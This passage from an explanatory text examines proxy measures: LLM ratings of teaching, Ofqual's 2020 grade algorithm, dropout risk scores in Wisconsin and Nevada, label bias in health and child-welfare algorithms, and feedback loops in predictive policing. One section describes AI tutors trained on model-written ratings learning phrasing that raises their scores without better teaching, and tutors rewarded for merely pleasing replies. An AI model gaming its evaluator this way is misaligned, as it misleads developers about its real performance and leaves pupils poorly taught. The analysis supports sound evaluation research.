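| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 | 56% |
| Dealing with pupils' mistakes | 0.02 | 51% |

The relationship for dealing with mistakes failed two of the researchers' seven checks of whether it was real. It would be unfair to expect models to do much better than this from a transcript.

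Random noise in the value-added measures would normally pull τ towards zero, not below it, so noise alone does not easily explain the negative results. But all the models rated the same lessons (about 300, judging by the number of ratings), so a chance pattern in those lessons could push many models' results in the same direction. Hardy and Kim report that their conclusions held when they adjusted for other influences on the results. Results from a second set of lessons would be more convincing, but the only other dataset with both expert ratings and value-added measures is not public.

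The measure is also a proxy. It depends on test scores, so a teacher can raise it by drilling pupils on likely questions, much as the Texarkana contractors raised their scores. It may also miss a good lesson's effect on pupils' curiosity or on what they remember years later. When a model's rating differs from the measure, the rating may occasionally reflect something the test left out. Hardy and Kim's results are therefore better evidence that agreement with experts is an inadequate check than that the models rate bad teaching above good. The results also cover only two grades and one subject, and the models are older than the strongest ones now available.

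### Tutors that learn from model-written ratings

The study matters for AI tutors because of how researchers judge them. The survey by Adak and colleagues found that researchers use ratings of the tutors' teaching, some written by language models, far more often than measures of what pupils learn.

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a tutor, has a language model rate them and keeps the one with the highest rating. If the ratings are normally distributed, the winner's rating will be about 1.87 standard deviations above average. The winner will on average teach 0.19 standard deviations better than a typical version if ratings and learning have a correlation of 0.1, and 0.19 worse if the correlation is −0.1. With the negative correlation, a more thorough search would produce an even worse tutor, and choosing from 1,000 versions would increase the expected loss to 0.32 standard deviations.

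Training a tutor on the ratings could do more damage than using them to choose among finished versions. The tutor might learn phrasing that the rating model associates with good teaching, such as questions that sound probing but do not help the pupil, just as GRE candidates could learn long words to raise their e-rater scores. The ratings would then keep rising after the teaching had stopped improving. Tutors trained on human preferences face a similar risk when people reward replies that merely please them.

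Adding a second language model as a judge may not help much if it makes the same errors as the first. A developer would learn more from a randomised trial of several versions of the tutor, followed by a delayed test that pupils take without its help. The trial would show whether the model's ratings rank the versions in the same order as the pupils' results. Until a developer has made that comparison, a high rating is evidence only that the tutor resembles a good teacher by another model's criteria. Hardy and Kim studied human teachers with whole classes, so model-written ratings might work better for a chatbot teaching one pupil.

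## Predicted grades and dropout risk scores

A marking program has a pupil's essay to work from, but in the summer of 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to grade pupils who had sat no exam. Wisconsin and Nevada have used software to estimate, years ahead, which pupils will not finish high school on time.

### How Ofqual calculated grades without exams

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams because of the coronavirus. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), each pupil was instead to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. The stakes were highest for A-levels, the exams taken at 18 that largely decide university places.

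Schools sent in the grade they expected each pupil to get in each subject, and ranked their pupils from strongest to weakest. The expected grades were generous, and would have raised the share of A-level grades in England at A or A*, the two highest, from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. Ofqual, the regulator, had already decided to standardise the grades. Its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) explained that universities and employers could then be confident that the results "carry the same currency" as those of other years.

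Ofqual called its method the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being a school or college. It was a fixed statistical rule without machine learning. For A-levels, it started from the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted for prior attainment, meaning how well pupils had done in their GCSEs, the exams at 16. National data show how often pupils with given GCSE results go on to get each A-level grade. Let c be the share of the school's past pupils who got a certain grade, q the share that the national data predict for this year's pupils, and p the share that they predict for the past pupils. The school's share of that grade in 2020 was then

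c + r(q − p),

where r is the proportion of this year's pupils with GCSE results on record.

Exam boards assigned these grades to students in the order their teacher had ranked them, and also adjusted grades across all schools to keep national results close to those of earlier years. For large classes, they used the teacher's ranking but not the teacher's proposed grades.

Past results are a poor guide to how a very small class will do, so Ofqual let pupils keep their teachers' grades where a school had about five or fewer entries in a subject. Where there were between five and about 15 entries, the model combined the teachers' grades with its own predictions, giving the teachers' grades less weight as the group got larger.

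### A strong pupil at a weak school

Suppose, with invented figures, 20 pupils at a school take A-level mathematics, and nobody there got an A or A* in the subject in the previous three years. Nineteen have GCSE results like those of their predecessors, and the national data predict that 4 per cent of such pupils will get an A or A*. The twentieth did much better in her GCSEs, and nationally 44 per cent of pupils with her results get an A or A*.

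The predicted share for this year's class is (19 × 0.04 + 0.44) / 20, or 6 per cent. Since c is 0, p is 4 per cent and r is 1, the school's share of top grades is 2 per cent. In a class of 20, that is 0.4 of a pupil, which rounds to zero. The teacher ranks her first and expects an A*, but the best grade available is a B. Her work on the course can't raise her grade any further because she is already at the top of the ranking.

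By the same arithmetic, if 5 per cent of the school's past pupils failed and this year's class of 20 looks similar, the pupil ranked last gets a failing grade, even if her teacher expected her to pass.

In the results published on 13 August, Ofqual's model lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' A-level grades, most of them by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. About 28 per cent of the resulting grades were A or A*, slightly more than in 2019, so national results stayed fairly stable, as Ofqual intended. But national totals can't show whether the right pupils got those grades, because the totals stay the same if two pupils swap grades.

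Ofqual had tested the approach by using it to "predict" the 2019 results. It had no teacher rankings for that year, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which made the test easier than the real task.

The exception for small groups made statistical sense, but it favoured private schools. Their classes tend to be smaller, so more of their pupils kept their teachers' generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 at comprehensives, the state schools that do not select by ability.

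After protests, ministers and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades on 17 August. Pupils instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records.

The school's record was a poor proxy for an unusual pupil's ability from the start. Nobody had distorted the record to influence the 2020 grades, so this was not a Goodhart effect. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of correspondence released under freedom of information law, includes a warning from before results day that pupils would be judged on their schools' prior attainment "and not on individual merit", and that the model would penalise improving schools.

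Ofqual's approach is still more defensible than its reputation suggests. Somebody had to issue grades, and universities had a limited number of places. Unadjusted teacher grades are also unfair, because pupils with cautious teachers lose out to those with optimistic ones. The final results were far out of line with those of 2019, which is what Ofqual had been trying to prevent. Its worst mistake was probably using a sound estimate for a whole class to set each pupil's grade, without giving exceptional pupils a quick way to show that their grades were wrong.

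### How accurately Wisconsin predicted dropout

A school's record can also help to decide where to send support, a use in which an error about one pupil does less damage. Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system applied machine learning to more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school. It was trained on whether earlier pupils had graduated from high school on time. Schools received a list of their pupils twice a year, with a green, yellow or red mark beside each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

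*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders, aged 13 or 14, with what later happened to them.

| Risk label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low (green) | about 83% | nearly 97% |
| Moderate (yellow) | about 6% | 83% |
| High (red) | about 11% | under 70% |

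The system ranked pupils fairly well. Given one pupil who graduated on time and one who did not, it would have rated the second as the greater risk about 80 per cent of the time. Its precision was a little over 30 per cent, meaning that most pupils with a red mark graduated on time.

This low precision is hard to interpret because a red mark is supposed to bring help, and if the help works, the prediction turns out wrong. Precision would have been zero if counsellors had got every red-marked pupil through school, but also if the model had flagged only pupils who would have finished without help.

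The scores also ranked some groups unfairly. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating on time was 80 per cent, the system predicted a chance of around 35 per cent for White pupils and closer to 60 per cent for non-White pupils. A counsellor who started with the pupils rated most at risk would therefore have reached the White pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

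### Whether the warnings raised graduation

The researchers estimated the system's effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just either side of the cut-off between labels. The department marked a pupil red if her predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. A pupil with a prediction of 0.754 therefore got a red mark and one with 0.756 a yellow mark, although they were practically identical. If a red mark leads to help that works, the graduation rate should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

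The comparison covered 1,888 pupils very close to the line, in districts whose staff had logged on to see the scores at least once a year. Those on the red side were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, with a plausible range from −2 to +11.6. The gain for yellow compared with green was 2.2 points (−2.7 to +7.1).

A true gain of 4.8 points would be worth having, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. The design also compares pupils with different labels rather than schools with and without the system, so it would miss the benefit if a counsellor used the list to help red and yellow pupils equally. It also tells us little about pupils far below the line, who were at the greatest risk.

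A randomised trial by the US Department of Education, covering 73 schools and roughly 38,000 pupils, avoids some of these problems. About half of the schools introduced an early warning system, and after a year slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent there than in the other schools. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failures, whereas Perdomo and colleagues report no effect beyond attendance. A year was too short to learn much about graduation.

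### Predicting from the school alone

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One used all the available data on each pupil and her surroundings. The other used only facts about her school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes, so it gave pupils in the same surroundings the same score.

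Of the 11 per cent of pupils that the full model rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent for the school-and-district model. The simpler model did nearly as well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race, and most pupils likely to drop out are in a few poor cities. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

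Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so a list of 11 per cent of them would have about 7,150 pupils. If help raises any flagged pupil's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, helping the pupils on either list would produce about 340 extra graduates a year. This equal result is the core of the argument that individual scores add little.

The argument depends on the help adding the same number of points for every pupil. If it prevented one dropout in eight, it would add 4.9 points on the full model's list and 4.0 on the school-based list, making the individual scores about a fifth more effective. But pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and higher test scores, so they may have been easier to help. No one has measured which of these possibilities is closer to the truth.

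A school-based list also misses struggling pupils in successful districts, much as Ofqual's model missed strong pupils in weak schools. But being left out of one programme is less serious than losing a university place, and well-resourced schools have more staff to notice a pupil in trouble. Perdomo told the technology news outlet The Markup (2023) that school-level data offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". A state can reduce class sizes or repair buildings for a whole school, but not for a single pupil. Perdomo and colleagues kept the same main conclusions in the version of the study that appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025. They caution against applying them to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

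### Why an accurate warning may not help

Dropout risk is a proxy for how much a pupil would gain from help. A pupil with a 40 per cent chance of graduating might work nights to support her family and gain nothing from after-school tutoring, while the same tutoring would raise another pupil's chance from 75 to 90 per cent. Even a perfectly accurate risk score would rank the first pupil as the higher priority, and a school that followed it would waste the tutoring on her.

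Some evidence of this gap comes from Nevada. Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, studied schools that received intensive support because the state had given them its lowest rating, one star. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the support raised test scores, but it did less for the pupils the state's software had rated most at risk than for their classmates. The Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) puts the gain in mathematics for all pupils in the county at 0.33 standard deviations, a large effect for schooling. These programmes were for whole schools, so help designed for high-risk pupils might still serve them better.

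A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. About two thirds of Wisconsin's districts looked at the scores at least once a year. The department recommended starting with the red-marked pupils and offered training, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that it never prescribed what schools should do for these pupils or systematically recorded what help they got. Despite having more than a decade of detailed records of who was at risk, the state therefore had almost no record of what worked.

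There is still a reasonable case for early warning systems. A counsellor with hundreds of new ninth-graders has to decide whom to see first, and a list ranked by risk is more useful than an alphabetical one. Small districts with too few past pupils to train a model can use data from elsewhere. An inexpensive list would be worth having even if it helped only modestly, as long as it did not replace funding for more counsellors.

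### Paying for pupils by risk score in Nevada

Infinite Campus, whose software schools use to manage pupil records, calculates a "grad score" from about 75 items of data on schoolwork, attendance, behaviour and signs of instability such as homelessness. A machine-learning model trained on earlier pupils turns these into a number between 50 and 150, and a low number means the pupil is unlikely to graduate on time. Education Week (2024) reports that schools in several states use the score to find pupils who need attention. Nevada uses it to distribute money, and was the first state to put a machine-learning measure of need into its school funding formula.

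Nevada previously paid extra for every pupil whose family income entitled them to free or reduced-price school meals. The Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Student Definition History* gives the figures before and after the change.

| | School meals, fiscal year 2022 | Grad score, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who attracted the funding | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra money per pupil | $243 | $3,137 |
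| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

The total more than tripled while the number of eligible pupils fell by about three quarters. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* puts the earlier number higher, at 288,000 for 2022–23. Much of the fall came from the law rather than the software. State law defines "at-risk" pupils as the 20% most in need of help to graduate, so the share stays the same however well pupils are doing overall. Nevada then excludes those who already attract funding as English learners or through special education, which reduced the number of flagged pupils from 97,395 to 63,049 in 2023–24.

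The pupils who lost eligibility were mostly poor children whose records looked good enough to keep them from being counted as at risk. The clearest measure of poverty in the data is direct certification, which automatically gives children free meals if their family receives public assistance. Only 36 per cent of directly certified pupils counted as at risk under the new score. The advocacy group Educate Nevada Now had warned in 2020 that the state might use a new definition to reduce the number of eligible pupils, according to its *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada’s Most Vulnerable Students*.

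A district could receive more money even when fewer of its pupils were eligible. Funding for Washoe County, which includes Reno, rose from $4.3 million for about 18,000 pupils to $15.4 million for 4,912, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk District and Charter Counts and Distribution*. A year later, the county received $10.4 million for 3,147 pupils.

That drop points to a practical problem with the score, which is that the funded group changes quickly. Tanner and colleagues found that between 2022/23 and 2023/24 the state's total fell by less than 4 per cent, but 47 per cent of the funded pupils left the group and nearly as many others joined. Some had moved away or switched to another kind of funding, but 27 per cent of the original group left because their scores changed. If Nevada had used direct certification instead, the equivalent figure would have been 12 per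 cent, and Washoe's count would have fallen by 7 per cent instead of 36.

Part of this turnover may come from a feedback loop. If a school spends the money well, its pupils attend more and get better marks, their scores rise, and the school loses the money. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* makes this complaint about the nearly 17,000 pupils who left the group because of their scores. The figures do not show how many had improved because of the funding. Only a fifth of pupils can qualify, so some whose scores barely changed may have lost their place because others fell below them. Districts still have an incentive to let a borderline pupil's attendance slide, which could in principle gain them about $3,000, but there is no evidence that any district has done so.

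The state argues that income is also an imperfect sign of need. In 2023/24, 82 per cent of Nevada's pupils qualified for free or reduced-price meals, so the old measure hardly distinguished one pupil from another, and $243 pays for little tutoring. Most pupils flagged by the score are also poor, with 96 per cent qualifying for the meals. The flagged pupils do struggle at school, with 60 per cent at the lowest of four levels in English tests, compared with 26 per cent of other pupils.

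The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the score is partly based on test results and course grades. Tanner and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the score predicts graduation accurately. Their remit also excluded a full study of whether the at-risk money improved results. Nevada therefore has less evidence about its score than Wisconsin had about its warnings, although far more money depends on the score.

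Outsiders cannot easily check the score. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* describes a legislator's objections to distributing public money by a formula the public cannot see. After hearing that the score flagged 24 per cent of boys and 17 per cent of girls, members of the state's funding commission raised legal and ethical concerns about gender as a possible input.

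Nevada has been reconsidering the system for more than two years. In March 2024 the commission voted to drop the fixed one-fifth share and let the State Board of Education decide every two years how many pupils qualify. A 2025 law then ordered a review of how the state identifies pupils in need. That August, a State Board subcommittee looked at four alternatives that would select from among directly certified pupils (Nevada Department of Education, *At-Risk Subcommittee Meeting Minutes*, 2025). In November 2025 the commission asked for ways to smooth out yearly swings and for an index with fewer variables that could match the score's accuracy.

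The fixed fifth was still law in May 2026. The Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) lists removing it as one of four possible subjects for the single bill the commission may request. By November, state and district officials were proposing changes to the wider formula to steady the budgets of districts that are losing pupils, according to *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?* (Hernandez, 2026).

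## Spending and official action as labels for need and harm

Wisconsin had a fairly clear label for its dropout scores, since a pupil either graduates on time or does not. Health services and child-protection agencies have no such record of how ill people are or which children are in danger. They do have records of their own responses, such as the money they spent or the children they took into care. Developers who train a model on these records use the response to a problem as the label for the problem.

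### How label bias arises

The response is often fuller for some people than for others. Let V be a person's true need and s the share of it that reaches the records. The label is then

Y = s × V.

Label bias is the error that occurs when s, the share of need or harm that the label records, differs between groups. If s is the same for everyone, the labels are all too low but still rank people correctly.

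Two hypothetical people each have a need of 10. The first has a regular doctor and an employer who gives her time off for appointments, so 90 per cent of her need shows up as recorded care. The second has neither, and only 60 per cent of hers does. A model that predicts recorded care perfectly gives them scores of 9 and 6, so a programme with a cut-off of 8 admits the first and rejects the second. That cut-off corresponds to a true need of about 8.9 for the first person and 13.3 for the second.

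This model predicts the label perfectly, so comparing its predictions with the labels would reveal no errors. More data of the same kind would only help it reproduce the 9 and the 6. Leaving group membership out of the inputs often doesn't remove the bias either, because other inputs, such as last year's spending, carry much of the same information. Dividing each label by the right s would remove it, but nobody can work out s without a separate measure of need.

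### Medical spending as a label for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who should benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its scores, inputs and training objective, as well as the patients' later health, a combination outsiders rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified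 patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

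The algorithm nevertheless predicted its label, spending, quite accurately. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Anyone who checked the scores only against spending would have concluded that the algorithm treated the two groups alike.

The bias came from the link between illness and spending. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients averaged $8,442, so equally ill White patients would have averaged roughly $10,240. The value of s for Black patients is therefore about 82 per cent of its value for White patients. Black patients should then be about 21 per cent sicker than White patients at any given score, according to the formula. That is reasonably close to the 26 per cent at the cut-off, given that costs do not rise in proportion to the number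 of illnesses.

All these patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including doctors' perceptions of Black patients, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and problems with transport, work and childcare that make appointments harder to keep. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

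### What a different label changed

To measure how much the bias affected admissions, the researchers simulated swaps at the cut-off. They compared the White patient just above it with the Black patient just below it, and exchanged the two if the White patient had fewer chronic illnesses. Repeating this until the patients at the margin were equally ill raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

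The well-known 46.5 per cent figure comes from the swaps, not from a corrected algorithm. The swaps used each patient's race and actual illnesses, whereas a real model has to predict illness and, in this case, does so without knowing race. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels, then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

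| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new label was worse at finding the most expensive patients, as the group it selected accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs instead of 16.5. But these programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, so avoidable costs are the measure closest to their purpose. The less biased label did almost as well on that measure, selecting patients who accounted for 18.2 per cent of avoidable costs,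 compared with 18.7 per cent under the total-cost label.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping its enrolment rate for each band, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9 per cent. A doctor sees one patient at a time, and a pattern like this is visible only across thousands of patients.

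The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced only the model's label, using an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

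This is one of the clearest successes for any remedy in the field, but nobody measured whether patients selected with the new label became healthier. The sickest people might not benefit most from the programme, just as a pupil at high risk of dropping out may gain little from tutoring. Also, if the health part of the index included chronic conditions, a count of those conditions was bound to improve. The count is itself a proxy with its own s, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses.

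The paper drew responses from regulators and industry. Government Technology identifies the product as Impact Pro. New York's regulators told its maker, Optum, to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman reported testing its own risk scores for the same bias. It is unclear from these responses how many hospitals now use scores trained on a better label.

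### What the Allegheny tool predicted

Label bias in medical spending kept people out of a programme they would have wanted. In child protection, a high score can lead to a visit from an investigator, so the families at a disadvantage are those with the fullest records.

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. They cannot visit every family, and staff often have only minutes to decide. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with these decisions. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, the county used it for calls about alleged neglect but not for allegations of abuse or severe neglect, which it has to investigate anyway.

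The tool's label was whether the agency removed a child from home within two years of the call. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers cannot observe future maltreatment directly, so they predict something like foster placement or another report to the agency. Removal reflects danger, but it also requires somebody to report the family, an agency to investigate and officials to decide that the child cannot stay.

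Official action can record too much as well as too little, because an agency sometimes removes a child who was not in serious danger. Let V now be the share of children in danger, s the share of them that the agency removes and f the share of other children that it removes. The recorded rate is then

Y = sV + f(1 − V).

In an invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 children, 50 of whom are in danger. In the first, neighbours and officials watch families closely. The agency removes 40 of the 50 and 19 of the other 950, perhaps because an investigator mistook poverty for neglect. In the second, it removes 20 of the 50 and 5 of the other 950. The labels therefore record 59 removals in the first neighbourhood and 25 in the second. A model trained on them will treat children in the first as more than twice as likely to be in danger, although the proportion in danger is the same.

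The inputs can add to the problem, since families who have used public services leave more data than families who paid for private help. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite an analysis that found the Allegheny designers had combined scores at household level, so a person could become "risky by association". The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which worked on the audit, objected to inputs that give families no means of recourse and so place them under "permanent suspicion" (quoted in HRDAG, 2023).

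Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the tool would have flagged two thirds of Black children for investigation and half of all other children, and that the county's staff disagreed with its scores at least a third of the time, according to WNYC's *The Biases Behind Predictive Algorithms for Child Welfare Tracking*. Saxena and Guha report that staff reduced the racial disparity in the tool's recommendations by overriding it. The county later told the Carnegie Mellon researchers that its analysts used different data, partly because one set of identifiers had errors. The researchers then re-ran their analysis, as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) explains.

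The gap is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it does not prove label bias on its own. In the formula, a group's Y can be higher because more of its children are in danger, because the agency catches more of those who are, or because it removes more of those who are not. Removal records alone cannot be used to tell these explanations apart. Obermeyer and colleagues could show bias because they had blood tests as well as bills, and child protection similarly needs a measure of harm that is separate from removal records.

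### The case for the tool

Before launch, the county commissioned an ethical review by the philosopher Tim Dare and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, they judged the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives and not using the most accurate measure would raise ethical problems. It is fair to compare the tool with hurried staff, who also make mistakes, rather than with perfect judgement. But a model can predict removals very accurately and still be wrong about danger, so the review's argument does not fully answer the objection to using removals as the label.

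The developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. The main alternative, another report to the agency, depends even more on who is watching the family.

They also compared scores with hospital visits, which do not depend on the agency's decisions in the same way, and found that children with higher scores had more visits. Moon and colleagues object that the agency would probably intervene once it considered a family high-risk, which could distort the comparison in either direction. Successful intervention would prevent injuries and hide some of the score's accuracy, while an investigator who sends a child for a medical check would add a hospital visit.

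*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) looked at decisions in Allegheny before and after the tool's launch and found no sign that staff followed its recommendations in a way that would add to earlier racial disparities. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites an independent post-launch evaluation, as well as research in which families and child-welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools.

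*Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes a mismatch between the tool's label and the decision Allegheny's call screeners were making. The screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's situation than on its statistical risk. The paper also cites a study of a different tool, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, that found no reduction in later maltreatment.

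### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether such a tool protects children comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool that predicts the same label as Allegheny's, removal within two years. They judged it by hospital records that its developers did not have.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports and choose about 30 per cent of them for investigation. The tool scored each child from 1, for a predicted chance of removal below 0.5 per cent, to 20, for a chance of 48 per cent. The score mainly summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard.

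Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children so that teams could see the scores for only half of them. Children kept their assignment if somebody reported them again. Teams did not have to consult the tool, but their notes show they did in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

The researchers then compared hospital visits of six kinds associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after assignment to exclude medical checks prompted by an investigation. When the team could see the scores, children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 3.4 fewer per 100 children. The plausible range runs from a 43 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. An index of all six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost zero to about 0.10. All six estimates pointed towards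 less harm, although none was clearly different from zero on its own.

Grimon and Mills named the six outcomes in advance but did not specify how they would combine them, which makes the index somewhat less convincing. They report similar results with several other ways of combining the outcomes. The most dramatic figure, a 60 per cent fall in the share of children with the worst 1 per cent of index scores, comes from an analysis that was not in the original plan, so it needs confirmation.

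The tool helped teams choose better which children to investigate within each level of risk. Teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate with or without it, and the total number of investigations did not change. When the team had seen the scores, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. Children whom the team decided not to investigate also suffered less harm afterwards when it had seen the scores.

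Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for what had changed. The meeting notes offer some support for this, since teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits also came almost entirely from complicated cases. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of being reminded to think about the past.

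The trial is evidence that a score trained on removals can help people who treat it as one fact among several, but it does not show that removal ranks children correctly by danger. Nor did the trial test making investigation automatic above some score. Grimon and Mills estimated that the score alone would have done worse on both harm and fairness than workers who had the score, but they relied on statistical modelling because the county could not legally base decisions on the score alone.

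The hospital records partly support the label. Among children whose scores the teams could not see, those with higher scores later suffered more harm. This largely answers the objection from Moon and colleagues, since staff could not have been reacting to the score, though they could still look up the history behind it.

The researchers would have learned little if they had judged the tool by its own label. They detected no effect on removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large one.

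The results on race are encouraging but limited. Without the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than that for other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The county is also 92 per cent white and richer than average, so the finding may not hold in a place like Allegheny. The trial is part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool with colleagues, which is another reason for caution. Registering the trial in advance and using outside hospital data reduce this concern but do not remove it.

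Oregon stopped using its child welfare prediction tool in June 2022, after Los Angeles County and Illinois had shut down theirs. Saxena and Guha connect these closures with racial bias and worse outcomes for families. A 2021 survey they cite found that 26 states had considered predictive tools in child welfare and 11 were using them. Oregon decided before the Colorado results were available, and those results do not prove it wrong, because they depended on experienced teams who discussed every case and could ignore the score.

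### When decisions create the next labels

Labels that record official action have a further weakness if an agency keeps retraining its model. An investigation can reveal grounds for removing a child, so if high scores lead to more investigations, they can also lead to some of the removals used to train the next model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data on which it is later trained or judged. The Colorado teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so such a loop would have had little effect there.

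Researchers have studied the process most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce it to one officer and two areas, A and B. They represent the crime records as an urn of coloured balls:

1. Each ball is a past crime record, with one colour for A and another for B.
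2. Each day, the system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer comes across a crime there, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime. Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, so that each should get half the patrols. The urn will settle on a split that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including 95 per cent of patrols in one area. The officer never learns that the areas are alike, because she collects less and less evidence from the one she rarely visits. If she had tossed a fair coin each day to decide where to patrol, she would have learned that the crime rates are equal.

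Suppose the officer comes across a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. B should then get 52.4 per cent of patrols. But when B has 52.4 per cent of the balls, it gets 54.8 per cent of the new ones, because the officer goes there more often and also finds slightly more crime on each visit. B's share of new balls stays above its share of the balls already in the urn, so its total share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

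The runaway effect can take a very long time to develop. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour would have to hold about 35 billion balls before B's share reached 90 per cent. With crime rates this close, old records and early luck would matter more than the runaway effect over any period that a police force plans for.

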